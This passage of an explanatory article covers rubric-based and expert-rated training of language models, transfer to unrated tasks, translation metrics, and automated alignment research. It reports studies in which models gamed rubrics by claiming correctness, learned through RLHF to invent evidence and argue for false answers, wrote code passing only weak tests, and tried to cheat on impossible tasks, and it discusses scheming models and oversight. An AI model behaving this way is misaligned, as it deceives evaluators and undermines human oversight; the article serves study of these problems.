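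Other remedies change the rubric or the training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality declined even as the total rubric score rose, and they compared answers on each aspect separately. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy gained credit by asserting that its answer was correct. When a judge regraded those answers and had to quote the text that met each criterion, the scores fell.

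A developer can also use rubrics to select training examples instead of to provide rewards. In the medical experiments, one model learned only by imitating a released set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, from 54.1 for the untrained model, and its coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. But it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, and a larger version lost 12 points on difficult science questions. This method could still be the better choice for a chatbot that answers worried parents.

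## Whether the training carries over to cases nobody rated

A poet may rate 5,000 pairs of poems, but users will then ask the trained model for wedding speeches, song lyrics and essays. Most of these requests are unlike anything an expert rated, so a developer who pays for ratings is paying mostly for their effect on work that nobody rated.

Whether training carries over to unrated cases depends on two separate abilities. The reward model has to accurately score outputs no expert has seen. The policy has to write well for prompts that never came up in training, when no reward model is scoring it. Either can succeed or fail without the other. If a developer trains only on poems, the reward model never has to score essays, so it doesn't matter that it can't judge them, and the policy may still write better essays.

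Whether the training carries over also depends on how far the new case is from the rated ones. If a poet rated the model's poems about goldfish, a poem about a war is close to those, while an essay is further away because it is a different kind of task. The judge can also change, and a poet of another school may dislike the goldfish poems that the first poet taught the model to write.

### What happened to translation metrics

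Machine translation researchers have trained models on professional ratings for years, and they test them annually. They call these models metrics, but a metric such as COMET is effectively a reward model. It turns the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation into three lists of numbers, and a small network learns to predict professionals' ratings from them. Most of the ratings come from WMT, an annual translation competition that often reuses the same kinds of text, such as news. In 2022 its organisers called these metrics "not only better, but also robust to different domains".

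Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested that claim on biomedical abstracts. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgements of translations by 21 systems in 11 language pairs. The abstracts' existing translations were of uncertain quality, so the researchers commissioned new reference translations and had other linguists check them.

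They measured agreement between metrics and linguists with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of pairs of translations that the metric and the linguist rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.3 means the two orders match for 65% of pairs.

τ also depends on how much the translations differ in quality, so a lower τ in medicine wouldn't prove that a metric had become worse. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over three simple formulas, which compare the words or characters of a translation with those of the reference and aren't trained on ratings. The metrics trained on ratings had a much smaller lead in medicine than on WMT texts, and some did worse than the formulas. BERTScore and Prism, which use language models but no quality ratings, kept their lead.

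The weakness came from the training on ratings. COMET and BERTScore use the same underlying language model, and training it on more medical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Medical ratings did help COMET, raising its τ from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. The first 1,000 therefore produced over 60% of the gain. The linguists earned $27.50 to $37.50 an hour, so 1,000 ratings would cost about $900 to $1,250 if each took two minutes.

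COMET was still the most accurate metric in medicine, though it had lost much of its advantage. The study covers only one new domain, and the judges changed along with the texts. The medical linguists classed 66% of errors as problems of fluency and 18% as problems of accuracy, compared with 47% and 44% in the WMT data. This may reflect differences in the texts, in which errors the judges noticed, or both. The researchers adjusted for how strict each annotator was, but that wouldn't remove differences in which errors they noticed. Some of the benefit of the 1,000 medical ratings may therefore have come from learning these linguists' habits.

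### Later tests of trained metrics

The WMT organisers made their test harder in 2025, with longer and more difficult passages and many new language pairs. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reported an upset. These are some of the results for language pairs with a reference translation, where 1 would be perfect agreement with human rankings:

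| Metric | Trained on translation ratings | Ranking single passages | Ranking whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | No | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | No | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Not by the organisers | 0.489 | 0.849 |

chrF, which counts matching strings of characters, beat two metrics trained on years of professional ratings. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they found that some developers had probably tuned their translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET, which inflated those systems' scores. Without those systems, COMET-22's result for ranking whole systems rose to 0.770, still slightly below chrF's 0.786.

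Metrics trained on ratings also had trouble with a new kind of error, in which some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues scored each metric by F1, which is high only if the metric finds most of the disastrous translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, the prompted models GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 scored 74% and 73%, and the metrics trained on ratings scored between 7% and 55%. A model that has learned only from professionals' marks may miss a new kind of mistake that the professionals themselves can recognise.

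By 2026, general language models were also the best judges of single passages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent report on its translation models, repeats the official WMT results. Gemini 3.6 Flash had an average score of 0.830, against 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.681 for xCOMET-XXL, a larger trained metric. WMT had changed its measures, so these scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. COMET-22 is also an old and much smaller model, and a prompted model based on Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.697, so the results don't prove that training on ratings is a mistake. They suggest that broad ability helps a judge with unfamiliar work, so a developer would probably do better to add expert ratings to a strong general model than to train a small one on ratings alone.

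A change of tone can be enough to make a metric misjudge a translation. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), researchers gave translation models instructions about the audience and purpose of a text. A language model judge scored the resulting translations higher than those made without the instructions, but xCOMET scored them lower. The two disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversation and social media, and in only about 10% on more formal text. When the researchers read the translations, they found that xCOMET had marked down some that were better but more informal. The reference translations were rather formal, which may have contributed. A policy trained on such a metric would learn to write formally even when an informal tone suits the audience better.

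Literary judgement seems to have the same limits, since the reward models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on writers' edits outperformed a general model only on AI-written prose.

### Why a lesson from one task can change another

A policy improves on an unrated task only if training changes something that the task also uses. We can make this precise for a small training step. Let J_A be the average reward on the task used for training and J_B the average reward on another task. A step of size η on the first task changes the second by about

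$$\Delta J_B \approx \eta \; \nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_B$$

Each gradient, ∇J, lists how much the reward would change if we nudged each of the model's parameters. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the other task improves, and if it is negative, the other task gets worse.

Suppose a model has only two adjustable habits, using plain words and leaving things unsaid. In poems, the gradient is 1 for plain words and 2 for leaving things unsaid. In essays, it is 2 and −0.5, so training on a poet's ratings of poems would also improve essays, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1. In instructions for a patient going home from hospital, it is 2 and −3, so the same training would make the instructions worse, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = −4.

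These numbers are invented, and a real model has billions of parameters. But the formula explains why training on one task can improve performance on a task in a different subject, and why it can also worsen performance in other fields. Developers who test only the tasks they expect to improve may miss the harm.

### From one long prompt to a conversation

Surge AI's ComplexConstraints training set provides one of the clearest tests with rubrics written by experts. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the set's 1,000 prompts and kept the rest for testing. On the held-out prompts, the model met an average of 57.9% of the criteria before training and 73.4% after. A Qwen model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training.

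They also tried two benchmarks by other teams. AdvancedIF, from Meta, tests how well a model follows complicated instructions, and MultiChallenge tests long conversations. The figures are the share of tasks passed:

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| – obeying a standing system prompt | 22.5% | 34.9% | 12.4 |
| – single requests | 34.1% | 40.1% | 6.0 |
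| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |
| – keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% | 22.1 |
| – using facts the user mentioned earlier | 59.5% | 65.3% | 5.8 |

Every training prompt was a single request, but the model improved most in conversations. Mehta and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep track of many requirements without dropping any, whether they come in one prompt or build up over several turns. The training prompts had a median of 19 criteria each. The largest gains came where the model had to keep following an earlier instruction, which fits this explanation. Mehta and colleagues haven't tested it, and they leave a controlled study to future work.

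The outside benchmarks have their own graders, so it is unlikely that the model only learned to score well with the judge used in training. Mehta and colleagues also didn't use these benchmarks to choose settings or decide when to stop training. But the results come from a single training run, so the researchers advise readers to trust the rough size of the gains more than the exact figures.

### From a computer shop to other office work

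Surge ran a second experiment on longer tasks. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support department for an invented seller of computer parts. The simulation contains more than 2,500 records, such as orders, products and warranties, which a model can search and change with 23 software tools. Experts wrote the tasks and the rubrics. A typical criterion requires the answer to point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.

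The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, with one pass through 1,000 tasks. The reward was the share of criteria an answer met, but in testing, a task counted as passed only if the answer met every criterion. On 150 held-out tasks, the pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Those tasks involved the same invented company, tools and records as the training tasks, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the company.

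Familiarity can't explain the gains elsewhere:

| Outside benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon's tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The model attempted each of the 108 tasks three times, and the number it solved on all three attempts rose from 10 to 19. Its average number of steps per task also rose, from 27.9 to 33.2.

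The researchers compared the model's work before and after training. When finding orders placed after a support request, the untrained model applied dates inconsistently, while the trained model compared them explicitly and left out earlier orders. This kind of care is useful in almost any office job, and the researchers believe that the gains on Toolathlon depend more on the tasks' structure than on their subject. They may be right, but they break down Toolathlon scores by task type only for the trained model, so a reader can't see where it improved most.

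### Rubrics without experts

Surge sells expert-written data, so it matters whether cheaper rubrics would have produced the same gains. Surge's researchers didn't try them in either experiment, and the paper on the computer shop leaves a comparison with simplified rubrics and artificial tasks to future work. Mehta and colleagues compare their gain of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF with the 6.7 points from RIFL, an earlier method that used model-written rubrics. But the two studies used different starting models and training methods, so the difference in gains could have several causes.

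In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory used rubrics written by a language model rather than by experts. The model turned scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with five to ten grading criteria. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer the questions without seeing the documents, while a judge model that could see them scored the answers. The average score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a model trained to imitate sample answers from the same documents.

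The trained model also improved on tests made from other sources. It gained 0.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.8 points on harder mathematics. Its score on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 25.2% to 33.9%. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that the GPQA score improved most because the test resembles the scientific questions used in training.

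GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the untrained model did no better than that. A model that knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34%. The training therefore brought out a modest amount of knowledge or reasoning that the model hadn't been using on this test. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics. Some of it might have come from practice with scientific questions of any kind, because the researchers didn't give GPQA to the model that imitated sample answers and so couldn't rule this out. Like Surge's result on ComplexConstraints, this one comes from a single run.

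### From medicine to machine learning

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between fields of research. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan to reach it. Another model, Qwen3-30B, learned to write the plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them using the criteria and seven general guidelines, such as being specific and overlooking no flaws.

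The researchers trained separate models on papers from machine learning, medicine and arXiv, an online archive covering eight mainly quantitative subjects. The model trained on medicine scored 15% higher than the untrained model on machine-learning goals and 17.5% higher on arXiv goals. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40 to 46 would count as 15%. The medical model also beat the model trained on arXiv papers on the arXiv goals, perhaps because the medical papers had passed peer review and were better on average.

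Three leading language models scored these comparisons. Human experts checked only the model trained on machine learning, and only on machine learning goals. Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The language models' majority verdict on the same comparisons agreed only modestly with that of the experts, with a kappa of 0.30. The transfer from medicine is therefore less certain than the improvement within machine learning.

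The model seems to have learned a good deal from the general guidelines. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the untrained version met 12.0% of the criteria. Training with the guidelines alone raised this to 20.9%, and adding the criteria from each paper raised it to 29.7%. So about half the gain could be had from the guidelines alone, which would suit any field. Goel and colleagues conclude that their models learned what is generally desirable in a research plan, such as thoroughness and detail.

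Thoroughness has drawbacks. The experts judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44%. During training, the copy that graded the plans rated them as increasingly economical, while a stronger model rated them as less and less so. If a habit of thoroughness carries over to other fields, needless complexity probably does too.

### Professional taste or general care

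The four experiments are similar enough to compare:

| Experiment | Who wrote the criteria | Where else the model improved | Did the team compare expert and non-expert rubrics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, complex requests | Experts | Other instructions and long conversations | No |
| Mehta and colleagues, computer shop | Experts | Other tasks with software tools | No |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | A language model | Science questions, slightly in mathematics | No |
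| Goel and colleagues | A language model, from papers | Other fields of research | No |

Models improved on new kinds of task in all four experiments, so the effect is probably real even though some were run only once. It also appeared in the two experiments where language models wrote the rubrics, so it doesn't depend on experts writing them. Expert rubrics may still produce more transfer, but we can't tell because the experiments also differed in model, task and test.

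The simplest explanation is that the models learned to be careful. They kept track of requirements, checked dates and left fewer gaps. The experts used their knowledge to decide what to require, such as a strong enough power supply, and that knowledge doesn't help on a test about grading homework.

If carefulness is all that transfers, a developer might get it more cheaply by training on requirements that code can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden letter. Mehta and colleagues cite some evidence against this: models trained on a small set of such requirements got better at those but failed to generalise to new ones. Variety may therefore matter, and it can come from experts who write about real work or from a language model with 100,000 documents.

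Taste is harder to assess because these experiments barely test it. Creative writing made up 6% of the ComplexConstraints prompts, or about 54 of the 900 used for training, and the overall score combines it with scheduling and business writing. A poet's preference for plain endings might carry over to essays, where explaining a good ending can also spoil it, but a preference for a certain kind of line break can't, because essays don't have line breaks. I would guess that taste transfers less well than care, because a requirement such as "keep it under 200 words" means the same thing in every kind of writing, while what makes a good ending varies. Evidence from office tasks can't settle this.

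### New experts with different standards

Changing the judges mattered little in two of these experiments. The model trained on Surge's rubrics still improved on AdvancedIF, for which different experts wrote the rubrics. The 25 researchers who compared plans for Goel and colleagues had not written the training criteria either. But almost everyone agrees that a model should follow instructions and that a research plan should be sound, whereas the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did not agree on what an AI should say about its limits.

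Testing a reward model against a new expert is also harder than it looks, because the new expert's ratings contain noise. If r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the quality that experts agree on, the correlation that a developer will observe is about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{R}$$

where R is the reliability of the new ratings. If one poet's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect reward model would show a correlation of only 0.45 with them. The average of ten such poets has a reliability of 0.71, and the same reward model would show a correlation of 0.85. A developer who tests with one new poet could easily reject a good reward model.

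Annotators' scores in Tencent's translation data were noisy. Ten annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. English translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them to make a standard. When the researchers compared pairs of translations of the same text, the average annotator's scores favoured the same translation as the standard in only 54.7% of pairs. The judge model described in *Hy-MT3* matched the standard in 59.9% of pairs, which was better than seven of the ten annotators.

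Averaging ratings doesn't help when two schools of poets want different things. Suppose the two schools' average ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and a reward model predicts the first school's ratings perfectly. If the model picks the best of 16 drafts, the chosen draft will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in the first school's opinion and about 0.9 in the second's. If the correlation were zero, the second school would see no improvement, and if it were negative, the second school would think the poems had got worse.

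### An experiment that would decide it

To find out whether expert taste carries over, a developer could train copies of one model on poems alone and test them on stories and essays. Each copy would use the same prompts and training method but a different source of reward:

- **Poets:** 5,000 choices between two poems, for $12,500.
- **Lay readers, same number:** 5,000 choices between the same pairs.
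- **Lay readers, same budget:** at $15 an hour, $12,500 buys 50,000 choices.
- **Checklist:** no opinions about quality, only requirements that software can check, such as the number of lines and the objects to mention.

Using two groups of lay readers separates the effect of the expert ratings' quality from the effect of their price. The checklist shows how much a model gains from practice at meeting requirements. Repeating each kind of run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

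A new group of poets, fiction writers and essayists would then compare the models' work without knowing which model wrote what. They should come from more than one school, and the developer should report the results for each school separately. If the true win rate of the model trained by poets is 55%, the developer needs about 784 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. If the true rate is 60%, 196 would be enough.

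Comparing that model with the three other models on poems, stories and essays would take nine sets of 784 comparisons. At five minutes per comparison and $150 an hour, these would cost $88,200. The choices used for training would add $25,000, since the 5,000 lay choices can be part of the 50,000. Before computing costs, the total is $113,200, less than a quarter of the $500,000 that Lambert estimates for a small preference data contract.

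If the poets' model beats all three rivals on essays, expert taste has carried over. If it wins on poems but not on essays, it has learned that taste only for poems, and the developer will have to pay for ratings in each genre. If the checklist model does just as well on essays, the gain there came from practice at meeting requirements, and poets aren't needed for that. If the model trained on the 50,000 lay choices wins, the developer should hire more readers instead of better ones, at least where readers' and writers' tastes overlap as much as they do here.

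The developer should also test the model on a few tasks where the training might make it worse, such as writing instructions for patients. Training on a poet's ratings could improve the model's essays but also teach it to leave the dose out of those instructions.

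## Work that experts cannot judge reliably

A lawyer who skims a contract in two minutes may miss a clause that she would have caught in an hour, and a developer can fix this by paying for the hour. But if she and her colleagues share a mistaken view of how courts will read the clause, paying for more time doesn't help, because they would approve the contract however long they studied it.

Extra ratings cancel out random mistakes but reinforce shared ones. Suppose experts compare two research plans, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, independently of the others. A majority of 25 experts will pick the better plan about 85% of the time. But if the worse plan has an attractive flaw that lowers each expert's chance of picking the better plan to 40%, a majority of 25 will pick the better plan only about 15% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to reward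 the flaw.

Unreliable expert judgment matters most when events can prove the experts wrong. It is less of a problem with poems, because informed taste is a large part of what makes a poem good. One of the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies thought the profession was poor at predicting suicide risk, and asking more psychiatrists wouldn't help much if they all rely on the same misleading signs.

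### How approval can reward persuasion

Suppose a model answers questions and gets a reward whenever a reader approves the answer. Its average reward is

$$P(\text{approve}) = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that readers approve, and f is the share of wrong answers that readers approve. Training can raise the reward by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing.

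Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and readers approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 60% of all answers. Raising the share of correct answers by ten percentage points would add four points to overall approval, while raising the approval rate for wrong answers by ten points would add five. On harder questions, where only 20% of answers are correct, the same increase in approval of wrong answers would add eight points, and the same increase in correct answers would still add only four. Making wrong answers more persuasive also weakens the incentive to be correct. If readers approved 65% of wrong answers, raising the share of correct answers by ten points would add only 1.5 points to overall approval.

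If an expert approves a wrong answer because a quotation taken out of context makes it look correct, training makes that kind of quotation more likely, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed this effect when they trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before training and 250 after, without telling them which were which.

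In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
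|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones.

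The programming result is less surprising than it looks. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The reward therefore missed errors that the evaluators would also miss, and the model exploited this. The reading experiments are stronger evidence because their rewards came from ordinary human judgements. In one of them, the people who supplied those judgements had no time limit, yet the trained model still misled readers who had only three minutes.

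These experiments mostly concern judges who lack time. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had as long as they wanted, so human readers could judge this work well given enough time. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. A current model would get more of the questions right, but it could probably also argue better for the answers it got wrong.

### Judging whether the next model is safe

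Alignment research may include work that experts misjudge even when they have plenty of time. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, popularised a distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

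In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute further divide fuzzy tasks into those that people can judge easily and those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. As an example of systematic error, the researchers cite 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

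Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents would help establish that the next one is safe, and people would deploy the next one if the evidence looked good enough. The plan's main product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it.

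The safety of a powerful model is difficult to measure directly, because nobody can responsibly give the model the chance to cause a disaster and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judging how far those results apply to the new model is a fuzzy task.

Researchers also have to combine many results that may share a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study would always find a safe model safe, and would wrongly find a scheming one safe a third of the time. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 530,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every study would find the model safe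 whether or not it is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 180 after the ten studies, roughly 3,000 times higher than if their errors were independent. Another ten studies based on the same theory would barely change it.

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes may be harder to find in research by AI agents:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
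- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to share errors.
- Agents can produce more research than people can check carefully.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be too difficult for people to follow.

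In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that experts miss. In alignment research, a false assurance that a model is safe could lead people to deploy a dangerous one before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the institute, argues that researchers who want to make models more capable can try an idea and measure the result, while alignment may have few tasks on which that kind of feedback is safe.

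Training can make an agent's reports safer to rely on even if reviewers then catch a smaller share of the errors in them. Suppose the reports contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, missing 18 in all. If training removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors, reviewers catch only 48% of the remaining errors, down from 82%, but they miss only about 10. The number of missed errors could still rise if training also makes subtle errors more common, as it did in the reading experiments, or if agents write many more reports.

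The comparison with human research is the least tested part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues do not count how many errors go undetected in AI and human research of the same kind. They cite some troubling behaviour in recent models, one of which tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but give reasons to expect harder-to-catch errors in future.

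One proposed way to train agents without relying on researchers' approval is to train them on a related task that is easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns little about honesty by predicting their results.

The other is *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions until the dispute comes down to one point a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle shared errors well, because a judge who correctly assesses each of ten studies still has to decide how much the studies depend on one another.

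### Working around missing judgement

Leike had already accepted part of this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic had spent much of 2025 trying to improve models on difficult fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His team's best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks they had correct answers for, so methods that make models reason better don't help either.

Leike still expects automated alignment research to work, because he thinks it can avoid most of these tasks. Some alignment problems have measurable results. Where research taste is needed, developers could train models on examples of it, or have them try many ideas and keep those that work. Models could also repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He says decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time.

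He also argues that people don't have to solve the hardest problem themselves. They only need to build a system about as good as they are at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to continue the work. Since it would work at a human level, human researchers could still understand what it did.

Jacob Pfau, one of the four authors at the AI Security Institute, objected in a comment on the post that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that copies of one model can't check each other in the same way. People also can't separate out the fuzzy judgements and inspect them on their own, because even routine programming involves dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to report.

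Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern. He expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, which would let them notice recurring errors and tell the models to avoid them. He thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much, and that developers could collect training data from alignment researchers for the rest. Pfau replied that an agent that had read and produced far more research than any person might develop good instincts that nobody could explain. People would then have to either follow those instincts without understanding them or give up much of the agent's speed.

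Repeating experiments is the weakest of Leike's remedies against shared errors. Repetition will probably expose a result that came from chance, but ten copies of a model that all misunderstand what an experiment measures can reproduce the same numbers and draw the same wrong conclusion. Leike also relies on human review, which assumes that people who can follow a piece of research can tell whether it is right. But the evaluators in the 2024 experiments wrongly approved answers even though they could read them.

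His argument is stronger for the near future. People can still test current models and correct many mistakes after release, so an overconfident assessment need not be a disaster. The institute's argument is strongest when a new model is so capable that a mistaken release can't be undone. Nobody knows whether automated research will be reliable by then.

### Whether skill spreads from checkable work

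A more optimistic view is that the problem will shrink without any special method. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as suggesting that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve models on other tasks. Some transfer to other tasks is plausible, because models that learned from rubrics in the earlier experiments improved on new kinds of office work.

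Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that checkability is a matter of degree and that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One example is LMCA, a benchmark that tests how closely models' scores for more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety match experts' scores. If progress since 2023 continues, models will match human experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

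METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

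*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement of alignment research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Human agreement was an estimated 77%, while Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model might be little better than guessing.

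It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from checkable tasks, because developers also train models on human feedback about writing, law and other professional work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that models write well because of this feedback, since people can judge writing fairly reliably. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train one copy of a model only on mathematics and programming and another on expert feedback as well, then compare them on tasks that require judgement.

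Even a large improvement on the checkable copy would not fully support the optimistic case. LMCA and TASTE both treat experts' opinions as the standard, so a model that agreed perfectly with the experts would repeat their mistakes, and one that corrected a mistake would lose points. These benchmarks can show that a model's judgments are getting closer to those of experts, but not that the model is reliable where experts are wrong.

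Another benchmark that Todd describes partly avoids this. A model designs experiments for improving a second AI model, and the benchmark measures how much computing power the designs need to reach a given result. A good design can score well even if experts would have rejected it. Todd reports that progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026, which is better evidence of independent judgement than agreement with a panel. But the benchmark covers research in which ideas are safe to try and results are easy to measure, which may not be true of alignment research.

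### Testing weak judges against a known answer

Researchers can study unreliable judgement by having non-experts supervise a model on a task that experts can do well. This is called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts work without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result to measure how far the supervision went wrong.

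The emotional-support study is suitable for testing whether an AI assistant helps lay readers judge replies, because its lay readers missed many replies that endorsed the user's view of a conflict. A developer could train one model on lay readers' approval and another on the approval of lay readers with an AI assistant that points out possible problems. Clinicians would then examine both models' replies. If the assistant helped, they would find fewer faults in the second model's replies.

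Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for anyone else. Ye and Benton used the same idea in an experiment where a small reward model learned from a stronger model's critiques. Such tests can measure how well a method corrects lay readers' mistakes, but they can't reveal a mistake that the experts share.

*Weak-to-strong training* replaces the human supervisor with a small language model, the teacher. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and researchers use the labels to train a larger model, the student. They measure the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR), as Ye and Benton did. In this setting, the PGR is 0 if the student is no more accurate than the teacher, and 1 if it is as accurate as it would be after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student reaches 75%, and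 training on correct labels would have brought it to 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

The student can do better than its teacher because it has already learned a good deal. If the teacher's mistakes are random, they contain no pattern to learn, and the student may rely on its earlier training instead. But if the teacher consistently prefers longer answers, the student can learn that preference too.

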